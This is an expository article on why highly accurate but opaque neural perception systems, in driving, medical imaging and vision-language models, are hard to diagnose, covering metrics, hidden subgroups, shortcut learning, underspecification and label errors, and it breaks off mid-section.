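# Diagnosing the errors of accurate but opaque learned perception systems

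## Learned perception systems and what it means to diagnose them

A perception system is software that turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". The data may come from a camera, a medical scanner, a microphone, or lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. To build a learned perception system, developers collect examples labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs mostly match those answers. Nobody writes down the rules that lead from the data to the statement. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) call such networks the backbone of perception in self-driving cars, robots and industrial automation.

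Many of these systems are highly accurate, but when one makes an error, people can't tell why from its test score or the millions of numbers inside it. Diagnosing an error means finding which part, input condition or training influence produced it, well enough to predict or prevent similar errors.

### One image through a network

ResNet-50, which is small by present standards, is a convenient network to follow. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the family it belongs to. ResNet-50 assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 classes, among them "goldfish" and "great white shark".

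Before a photograph of a shark enters the network, software shrinks it and crops it to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 64 small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, 7 by 7 for each colour, and at each position the layer multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products. This yields 64 maps, each showing where one simple pattern is strong or weak. Later layers do the same to the previous layer's maps, setting negative sums to zero along the way. The maps become smaller and more numerous until there are 2,048, each 7 by 7.

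The network then averages each of these maps into a single number. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step and pointed out that it sums out the spatial information, so the network no longer has a record of where in the picture the evidence lay. The resulting list of 2,048 numbers is the image's embedding. Anyone can extract it by removing the final layer, as the sample code on Hugging Face's *resnet50.a1_in1k* page does. Embeddings matter for diagnosis because images that the network processes in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings.

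The final layer computes one score per class, again as a weighted sum. A formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $p_i$ its confidence. With only three classes and scores of 5, 3 and 1, the confidences are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The class with the highest confidence becomes the label.

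Calling this number "confidence" is misleading. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, warn against interpreting it as the probability that the label is correct, because the formula assumes a closed world in which one of the listed classes must apply. A photograph of something outside the thousand classes still gets a thousand confidences that add up to 1, and one of them is the highest.

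### Training and scoring

Before training, the network's weights are random, and so are the labels it assigns. The training procedure compares the network's confidences with the correct label, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the mismatch, and makes that change. Kaiming He and colleagues ran it on 1.28 million labelled photographs, 256 at a time, for up to 600,000 steps, so each photograph was used up to about 120 times.

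Developers score a trained network on images they kept out of training, called the test set, to find out whether it works on new images. A held-out set that they also use to choose between versions is called a validation set. Accuracy is the share of held-out images that the network labels correctly. PyTorch, a software library for building networks, lists an accuracy of 80.858 percent for its default ResNet-50, which means about 9,570 wrong labels on the 50,000 validation photographs in the ImageNet collection.

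A detector needs finer measures, since most of the places it checks contain nothing of interest. Suppose that a pedestrian detector judges 10,000 image regions, of which 200 really show a pedestrian:

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Output "pedestrian" | 180 | 98 |
| Output "no pedestrian" | 20 | 9,702 |

Accuracy is (180 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 98.8 percent. Precision is the share of "pedestrian" outputs that are right (180 of 278, or about 65 percent). Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector found (180 of 200, or 90 percent). The false positive rate is the share of empty regions that it wrongly marked as pedestrians (98 of 9,800, or 1 percent). A stricter threshold for the output "pedestrian" usually raises precision and lowers recall, so choosing a threshold means trading false alarms against missed pedestrians.

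The same arithmetic applies to a run-time monitor, a component that checks a system's outputs during operation and raises an alarm when one looks untrustworthy. The monitor is meant to detect errors instead of pedestrians, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that trigger an alarm.

### One object through a vehicle

In addition to a label for each object, a self-driving car needs the object's position, speed and predicted position two seconds ahead. A chain of programs works these out in stages. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* documents such a chain in open-source driving software.

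Say a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. In the detection stage, a network processes the latest sweep of lidar points and outputs candidate objects, each with a position, a shape, a class and a score. The class comes from a fixed list. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists twelve classes, including car, pedestrian, animal and "unknown". The default detector drops every candidate that scores below 0.35, so a pedestrian at 0.34 does not reach the next stage by this route. The tracking stage matches the new detection to objects from a moment earlier, gives the pedestrian an identity number and estimates a velocity. Prediction then extends the track into a future path using a lane map. The planning software uses the result to decide whether to brake.

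An error early in the chain can cause larger errors in later stages. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described this in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software predicted paths partly from an object's class. If it classified something in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it generally assumed the object would move along the lane with the traffic. If it classified the object as "other", it assumed no movement at all. With this design, a wrong class produces a wrong path even when the measured position is exact. Later stages can also compensate for errors. For example, Autoware's tracker keeps an object on its list when one detector briefly misses it.

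An error is an output that differs from what is true of the scene, and a failure is an error that has harmful consequences for the system using the output. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, illustrates the difference with a common programming mistake, in which a program writes one location past the memory it should use. The mistake is only an error if nothing depends on that location, but it is a failure if a safety-critical process keeps a value there.

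In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network encounters an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop, and labels it as a different sign that also orders them to stop. The output is wrong, but the car behaves correctly. If the network had labelled the sign as something harmless, the car would have driven on. Abrecht and colleagues describe such cases in the terms of ISO 21448, a safety standard for vehicle functions that can be dangerous even when no part is broken. The network has an insufficiency (here, no training on signs of that kind), a triggering condition activates it (the sign appears), and the network produces a wrong output, which may or may not lead to hazardous behaviour. The insufficiency is the same whether or not the car stops, so someone who investigates only failures misses most of the evidence about it.

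### Diagnosis without a specification

A system is opaque when people can read out its whole computation and still not find reasons in it that they can follow. For example, PyTorch publishes all 25,557,032 weights of ResNet-50 in a 97.8-megabyte file, so a person could in principle redo by hand the roughly four billion multiplications and additions that produce the label "great white shark". No step in that calculation would state that the image shows a shark because it has a dorsal fin.

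Some learned models have parts that a person can interpret. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) mentions a Bayesian network for weather prediction whose parts stand for things like temperature and type of precipitation, so a forecaster can check each one. But in a deep network, training determines the intermediate features, and few of them match anything people have a name for.

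Gilpin acknowledges that people are opaque too. Someone who smells smoke cannot justify the smell, but can still fit it into an account of what happened next ("I smelled smoke, so I told everyone to leave"). Gilpin wants machines to do at least as much. The comparison suggests that a reason for every perception is too much to ask, but diagnosis requires only the causes of the wrong ones.

Even that is harder than in ordinary engineering. When a car's brake light stays dark, a mechanic knows what each part should do: the switch closes when the driver presses the pedal, the wire carries 12 volts, and the bulb lights at 12 volts. The mechanic tests the parts in turn until one doesn't meet its specification, which identifies the fault. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics and software, relies on the same idea. As Salay and colleagues explain, it assumes engineers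 have specified each component completely and can trace its behaviour back through the design to the hazards the design should prevent.

Dictionary definitions don't give a usable specification for recognising a pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers Merriam-Webster's "a person going on foot", which excludes anyone in a wheelchair, and then "person", which includes everyone sitting in a car. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) uses a more precise definition, under which a detection is safe if the network's box strictly contains the labelled box around the pedestrian. This can be computed, but it still depends on whoever drew the label to decide what counts as a pedestrian.

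The training examples therefore serve as the specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls training data an implicit specification, though not a mathematically precise one. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) rejects the substitution because a specification covers a potentially infinite range of cases, while a training set covers only the cases it contains. A case the network gets wrong is usually a new one, so the only standard for checking its answer may be a person's judgement that it should have been different.

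Salay and colleagues suggest a partial specification, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false positives. They doubt that rules could replace the training examples entirely, because human categories are hard to define by rules, and they regard this as a reason to use learning in the first place. Retraining makes diagnosis harder still, because even with the same data it can produce a network with quite different internals, so what engineers learned about the old version may not hold for the new one.

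An engineer who suspects that a network misses pedestrians because of, say, wet asphalt can't check this against a data sheet, as a mechanic can with a faulty part. The engineer has to confirm the suspicion by using it to predict further misses, or by showing that removing the cause stops them.

### Larger models, fewer joints

Separate stages at least give an investigator places to look for an error, but the industry is merging them. Early developers of self-driving cars relied on specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians, one for cars and one for green lights. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by Waymo, which runs a driverless ride service, calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's alternative, in which one large network fuses camera, lidar and radar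 data into objects and embeddings. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, runs beside it for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle next to an open lane. A third network turns the output of both into predictions and a trajectory for the car.

Tesla went further and replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design, in which training shapes the whole path from sensors to driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference the company had once preferred modules "because it was so much easier to debug". Waymo also trains its system end to end, but keeps an explicit list of objects in the middle, which engineers can compare with what was on the road, and a separate layer that checks each planned trajectory. The list helps engineers diagnose errors, but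 it probably doesn't expose all of them, because the system also passes along embeddings, and an error in those could affect the driving even when every object on the list is correct.

General-purpose vision-language models also make perception errors, even on elementary tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of leading models, visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped little or not at all on the visual questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53 percent of 8,573 wrong first attempts by 24 models to perception. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80 percent of the failing models failed for the same reason, which suggests a cause the models share rather than quirks of individual networks.

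These models answer in sentences, but that may not make them less opaque. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), four models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered three times out of three that a person was looking toward the observer, when the person's head faced forward but their eyes were turned to the left. The benchmark's commentary attributes this error to confusing head pose with gaze, but warns that such descriptions do not establish a mechanism. It also shows a case in which a model answered correctly but explicitly pointed to the wrong place for the evidence.

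A plausible description of an error is therefore only an early step. Engineers first check whether the errors fall into groups they can describe. They then look for an explanation of a group, in the inputs or inside the network, and test it by changing the suspected cause. If the explanation holds up, they repair the data, the network or the surrounding software, and check that the repair has not produced new errors elsewhere. Some errors will still be missed because, as Schotschneider and colleagues note, testing cannot cover every edge case. Run-time monitors can help with these by checking the network's inputs, internal values or outputs while it runs.

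## Why high accuracy reveals little about the remaining errors

A high test score is good evidence that a perception system works on inputs like those in the test. It is much weaker evidence about how often inputs that cause errors come up, what those inputs have in common, and what would fix the errors. This has several causes, and collecting more test images helps with only some of them.

### Too few errors to study

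A classifier that is 99.9 percent accurate makes about 10 errors on a test set of 10,000 images. If those errors have several causes, an investigator has only a few images of each. Someone who notices that three of the ten show wet roads can't tell from those images alone whether wet roads cause errors or are just common.

A condition that occurs once in 5,000 images appears about twice in a test of 10,000 images. If the classifier gets half of the images with this condition wrong, the test will contain one such error on average, and there is a 37 percent chance that it will contain none. To collect 100 examples of the condition, developers would have to label about 500,000 images, unless they already knew what to look for.

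Even a test without errors leaves room for a fair number of them. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A pedestrian detector that finds all 300 people in wheelchairs in a test may still miss up to about 1 percent of people in wheelchairs in general. If the test includes only 30 such people, the detector may miss up to about 10 percent. These figures assume independent trials, so ten video frames of the same wheelchair count for little more than one.

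Small groups are also unreliable for choosing between versions of a network. In most of the experiments in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), each minority group had only two validation samples. A network that guesses randomly between two classes gets both samples right a quarter of the time, so about five out of 20 such networks would get both right by luck. The study found that validation scores consistently overestimated performance on the test data and sometimes led to the wrong choice of training settings.

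### What an average leaves out

Accuracy is an average in which each subgroup counts in proportion to its size. If a subgroup makes up 1 percent of the test set, a system that gets every image in it wrong loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. Nobody will notice the failure unless someone has labelled the subgroup.

Medical labels are often coarse. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) point out that the label "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung or at its edge. They call unrecognised subsets like these "hidden stratification" when they affect a system's performance and the patients who depend on it.

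In one example, a network found 98.1 percent of 643 hip fractures. When a radiologist labeled the fractures in more detail, it turned out that the network had found only 90 percent of the 38 subtle ones. These made up 6 percent of the cases but about 4 of the 12 misses. The difference was statistically significant, but four images provide little evidence of what went wrong.

One neural network detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its misses noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The network's AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance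 on patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

A hidden subgroup can also be large. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, degenerative joint disease was the most common of the three subgroups that a radiologist labelled, yet a neural network's AUC was 0.76 for that subgroup, against 0.91 overall. The dataset's own labels marked only 60 percent of these cases as abnormal, so some of the network's apparent errors may have been errors in the labels.

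More recent work treats the problem as unsolved. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures don't always correspond to the metadata developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to properties of the image signal, which clinical records don't contain. A hospital could split its results by age, sex and scanner and still miss the group on which its system errs.

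### Right answers from the wrong evidence

Besides marking out an easy group of patients, the chest drain was probably also a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show how a network that relies on a shortcut can still pass a test. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by position rather than appearance.

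At least three rules fit the training pictures: one based on shape, one on location and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would also do well on any test set from the same source, so a million more test pictures of that kind would not reveal which rule the network had learned.

Natural data contain similar coincidences. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. The detector combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions, but it failed on scans from new hospitals. Gilpin mentions a cancer classifier that had learned the scanner's resolution.

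Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured how few pixels a network needs to classify an image confidently. They repeatedly masked the pixels whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until they had the smallest set that kept it above a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, networks stayed 99 percent confident with less than 5 percent of the pixels on average. A network trained on ImageNet needed about 9 percent of the pixels to stay 90 percent confident, and these often lay along the borders of the image. The pixels kept for a pizza traced the plate and the table, and those for a traffic light were patches of sky. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for this high confidence based on regions where people see nothing relevant. Four people who tried to classify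 CIFAR-10 images from 5 percent of the pixels got 19 percent right, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

To test whether the pixels held real information, the researchers trained new networks on those pixels alone. One type scored 92.5 percent on test images reduced in the same way, as well as networks that had used whole images. With a random 5 percent of the pixels, it scored only 50 percent. However, the original network had the whole image available when the pixels were selected, so the selection itself may carry some information about the class. The experiment also shows only that these pixels are enough to classify an image, and a network may well use the rest of the image when it is available. But the sufficient sets of pixels were consistently smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, which suggests a link between overinterpretation and errors.

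In MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Brandon Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem". The signals the model relies on are valid throughout the dataset, including the test set, so measuring accuracy can't expose them.

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) defined 22 settings for JPEG compression and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They then compressed a chosen share of each class's training images with that setting and trained a ResNet-50. As the share rose, accuracy went up on test images with the same link between compression and class, but eventually went down on the original test images. Developers with only the matching test set would have seen the score improve while the network got worse at recognising objects.

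Such links also arise without tampering. In about 40 million web photographs with camera data, pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Training on blurred, recoloured and greyscale copies made networks much less sensitive to such traces.

### Whether larger models still take shortcuts

Many of these results come from networks that are small by present standards, so larger models might not have the same problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested this on 194 models that match images with text. One of its tests, UrbanCars, uses composite pictures of a city car or a country car against an urban or rural background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The measure is worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination where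 it does worst.

Larger models were generally better on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. (A value of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) On UrbanCars the correlation was 0.05. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1 and 83.0 percent, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4 and 31.2 percent, the latter worse than random guessing between the two possible answers.

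Training data made more difference than model size. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7 percent on the worst group, compared with 54.1 percent for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The largest model tested had 3.6 billion parameters, and much larger ones might do better.

Models that give written answers to questions about images have this problem too. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that they often rely on the background that usually accompanies an object. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that after extra training on images with misleading cues, two such models became more accurate on images of that kind and less accurate on ordinary ones. Shortcuts may have been raising their accuracy on ordinary images, although the extra training on unusual images could also have reduced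 it in other ways.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. On average the models kept 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had reached with images, though some of that accuracy is what guessing would achieve on multiple-choice questions. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, without the X-rays, it outscored all the leading models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Those four models have since been replaced, but testing newer models doesn't fix a benchmark whose wording gives away the answers.

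### Equal scores, different systems

Two networks can have the same score and still make errors on different images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the starting weights. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on distorted versions, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation between copies.

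| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies differed from one another about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its score on distorted ones. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16 percent of the ImageNet photographs and 51 percent of the ObjectNet photographs.

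D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many different networks fit the training data and the test set equally well, and chance decides which of them training produces. If the data alone had determined which shortcut the network learned, all the copies should have had the same weakness. Carter and colleagues found something similar with their reduced images. One network was 94.8 percent accurate on the 5 percent of pixels selected for it, but a second network of the same design reached only 25.8 percent on the same pixels.

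Medical imaging provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but a statistical check suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference. For ten copies of a skin-condition classifier, the variation across most skin types could have been sampling noise.

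Researchers still find that models with similar accuracy disagree on individual cases. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, call a group of such models a "Rashomon set". *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that models of similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions on up to about half of the cases. The share of conflicting predictions depended on the source of randomness, and some sources produced models that were both more accurate and more consistent.

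Accuracy on familiar images can, however, predict accuracy on unfamiliar ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) examined networks of many designs and found that this relation was almost perfect for several kinds of change in the data and weak for others. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation follows a moon-shaped curve instead of a straight line when the data contain misleading correlations. These findings are compatible with underspecification. A network with 90 percent accuracy will usually do better in new conditions than one with 60 percent, but accuracy doesn't help anyone choose between two networks that both have 90 percent, or predict which images each will get wrong.

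### No faulty line to find

When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can often trace it to one line and fix that line without changing the rest. ResNet-50 has no equivalent line to fix. Its final layer has about 2,000 weights for each of its thousand classes, or 2 million in all. The other 23.5 million weights are used for every class, so adjusting one to correct the classification of a shark photograph also changes the calculation for goldfish.

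A single cause in the training data can also have effects throughout the network. Stojnić and colleagues linked only JPEG compression to the classes, but after training the network's embeddings also held more information about resizing, camera make and aperture. Training had made the network more sensitive to fine traces in the pixels generally, rather than producing a separate JPEG detector that an engineer could remove.

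The exceptions to a shortcut may not share a mechanism. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) studied networks trained on data with misleading correlations, such as Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. Kumar argues that a trained network handles the typical pictures with one shared rule and fits the exceptions individually. As evidence, the same small disturbance changed the network's answer far more often for the exceptions than for the typical pictures. The original network reached only 57.3 percent accuracy on the worst group. An investigator might identify the shared rule but find no general rule that explains the exceptions.

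Researchers can sometimes trace an error to particular units inside a network. They then have to find out by experiment what those units do.

### Elementary errors in the best models

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, shows that models with very high scores can still be unreliable when questions are repeated or slightly changed. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each made up of a question and three close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single attempt, the top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. A stricter measure counts a family as correct only if the model answers all four versions correctly four times each. By this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 percent.

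GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent on a single attempt, and most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. It got all 16 answers right in 92.4 percent of the families, compared with the roughly 70 percent expected if its errors had fallen at random. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

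The questions that models got wrong were hard to characterise. For the top 12 models, most question families with any wrong answers had them on only one of the four versions. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three caused hardly any errors. Something specific to that version must have caused the failures, and the label "spatial reasoning" does not identify it.

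Visual errors made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. In most of these, models misjudged a position, direction or path (31 percent of all wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23 percent). Another AI model assigned these categories, and a second model's labels matched in 84 percent of cases. The percentages don't measure how often such errors occur in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

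Changing how images are presented can also matter a great deal in medical work. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested how well models could judge whether medical images line up. Only the most recent models did well on most of the tests, and no model without special training got more than 75 percent right when the images were shown as contours.

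Human performance is a poor guide to where such errors will occur. When human volunteers tried candidate questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, they did best on the visual ones and worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation. The models showed the opposite pattern. Questions that all four volunteers answered correctly were no easier for the models than those that one volunteer missed.

### People cannot justify a perception either

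Expecting a network to justify its perceptions may seem unfair, since people can't justify theirs either, as Gilpin's example of the smell of smoke showed.

Gilpin replies that people can fit a perception into a longer story. This matters for diagnosis because other people can check the story. If there is smoke in the building, the neighbours should smell it too, and somebody should be able to find the fire or the burnt toast. Gilpin makes the same point about a stomach ache. People with a stomach ache can't inspect the organ responsible, but they can suspect spicy food, a heavy meal on an empty stomach or the appendix, and each suspicion gives them something to check. Gilpin admits that it is hard to tell which explanation is most plausible, and leaves that to future work.

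The same approach could work for a machine even if its network stays opaque. Suppose a car's perception system reports a lawnmower on the road. Gilpin notes at least two possibilities, a real lawnmower or a defect in the perception system, and says the car should consider the consequences of both. Software outside the network can do this reasoning using only the network's output and some knowledge of roads and lawnmowers.

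The comparison with people has limits, though. People have experience of human mistakes, so they can often guess when a witness is likely to have misjudged something. The reversed order of difficulty in *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that this experience doesn't carry over to networks. Geirhos and colleagues add that people also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but are affected much less than networks when those surroundings are missing.

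A machine can also easily produce an account that has nothing to do with its input. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images, the models often described them anyway, in detail and without expressing doubt. Gemini 3 Pro frequently diagnosed serious conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma, when asked about medical images that did not exist. The researchers found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those the models gave for real images. An explanation from such a model is useful only if people or other software can check it against evidence that the model did not supply, such as a second sensor or the next frame of video.

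## Sorting the errors and finding where they cluster

A test produces a list of outputs that disagree with the labels. Some of the labels are wrong, so the investigator has to check them before looking for causes in the network. The investigator then sorts the remaining errors by type and looks for groups of inputs on which errors are unusually common.

### Wrong labels

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine et al., 2022) reviewed the apparent mistakes of ViT-3B, an image classifier with three billion parameters, on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Earlier reviewers had listed several correct classes for photographs that showed several objects, so the classifier's answer usually counted as correct if it named any of them. Its answers still didn't match the labels on 676 photographs.

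On 221 of these, ViT-3B gave an answer that no earlier model had given, so nobody had judged it yet. Five researchers judged each of these answers separately, discussed the cases where they disagreed, and then voted. Discussion helped because one person sometimes noticed evidence that the other four had missed. In one photograph, the classifier had called a yellow car a taxi, though only its colour suggested one. The researchers worked out the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of taxis there, and found the same car model and licence plate design.

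After a second review of the whole list, the reviewers removed 298 of the 676 cases, or 44 percent, because the classifier's answer was correct or debatable, or the label was faulty. They found similar proportions when they reviewed new answers from a second classifier and a sample of errors on a newer set of photographs.

An audit of photographs on which the classifier and the label disagree misses those on which both are wrong in the same way. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, avoided this problem by annotating all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs from scratch. Seven trained annotators, who could consult suggestions from several models, drew boxes around the prominent objects and named their classes. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, 33.3 percent of the photographs showed objects of more than one class, and 3.8 percent showed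 nothing from the thousand classes. Some wrong labels are hard to spot, such as that of a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper, a snake that looks almost identical to non-experts. The annotators confirmed the error by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

The new labels changed some scores much more than others. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5 to 77.6 percent, partly because the new scoring accepts any of the classes in a picture. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose only from 91.33 to 91.38 percent. It had probably learned the habits of ImageNet's labellers, so some of its wrong answers had already counted as correct under the old labels.

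Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that most of the images every model gets wrong are mislabelled, so a diagnosis cannot assume that they are the hardest. All 66 classifiers in one comparison failed on 1,892 ImageNet photographs. According to new annotations, 61 percent of these had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of all photographs. Another 26 percent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11 percent were correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

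A short calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of all labels is wrong, and that a filter keeps a share $f$ of all images and a share $c$ of the mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels among the images it keeps is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Guo's figures ($\pi$ = 11.1 percent, $f$ = 3.8 percent and $\theta$ = 61 percent) imply that the filter kept about 21 percent of the mislabelled photographs ($c$) but fewer than 2 percent of the correctly labelled ones. Mislabelled images are overrepresented among the failures because classifiers seldom reproduce a wrong label.

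Corrected labels are also uncertain. Guo compared the new annotations with an older, independent set of corrections. The two sets agreed on only 86 percent of the photographs about whether the original label was right.

A different problem in object detection datasets is that many objects have no label. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four widely used datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Annotators first marked every object they could see with a point. Others drew a box around each object, and at least 11 people then chose its class. This raised the number of labelled objects by 40 percent in COCO, which contains everyday scenes, and by 60 percent in KITTI, which contains street scenes. Part of the increase in KITTI came from regions that the original annotators had deliberately left out.

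On COCO, the missing boxes amounted to 44.1 percent of the original number of boxes, while boxes with a wrong class amounted to 0.7 percent. Most of the missing objects were small or ambiguous. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was nearly certain, the missing boxes came to 7.3 percent. If a detector finds a person whom the annotators overlooked, the test counts the detection as a false positive. Software that finds label errors would save a lot of work, but Penquitt and colleagues found that methods that worked well on artificial errors had trouble with real ones.

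### The mistakes that remain

Vasudevan and colleagues sorted the 378 genuine mistakes of ViT-3B into four types:

| Type of mistake | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | A wall clock called a sundial | 64.0% |
| Giving a similar class to an object outside the thousand classes | A chinchilla called a hamster | 14.3% |
| Naming something that the surroundings suggest | A desk with a monitor and mouse called a desktop computer | 13.8% |
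| Not recognising an unusual example of a class | A stove called a hamper | 7.9% |

They also judged 155 of the mistakes (40.7 percent) to be "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong and would probably not make them. Yet the classifier was more accurate overall than the best human labeller in an earlier study.

The researchers counted 481 confusions between pairs of classes, and most pairs came up only once or twice. The two most frequent pairs, one of which was American chameleon and green lizard, came up five times each. Cleaning or adding training data for a handful of classes would therefore fix only a small share of the errors.

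The third type in the table is a guess about a cause, since nobody can see from a photograph which part of it misled the network. The researchers looked for supporting evidence in the training data. For a hammer that ViT-3B had called a shovel, they compared embeddings and found that the ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. The hammer was also standing upright outdoors, and no other validation picture of a hammer showed one in that position. This makes the guess more plausible, but only an experiment that changed the hammer's position or background could confirm it.

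A panel of five can't review the errors of hundreds of models. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote software that sorts errors into much the same types, and applied it to 962 models. The software goes through the possible explanations in order of severity and stops at the first that fits:

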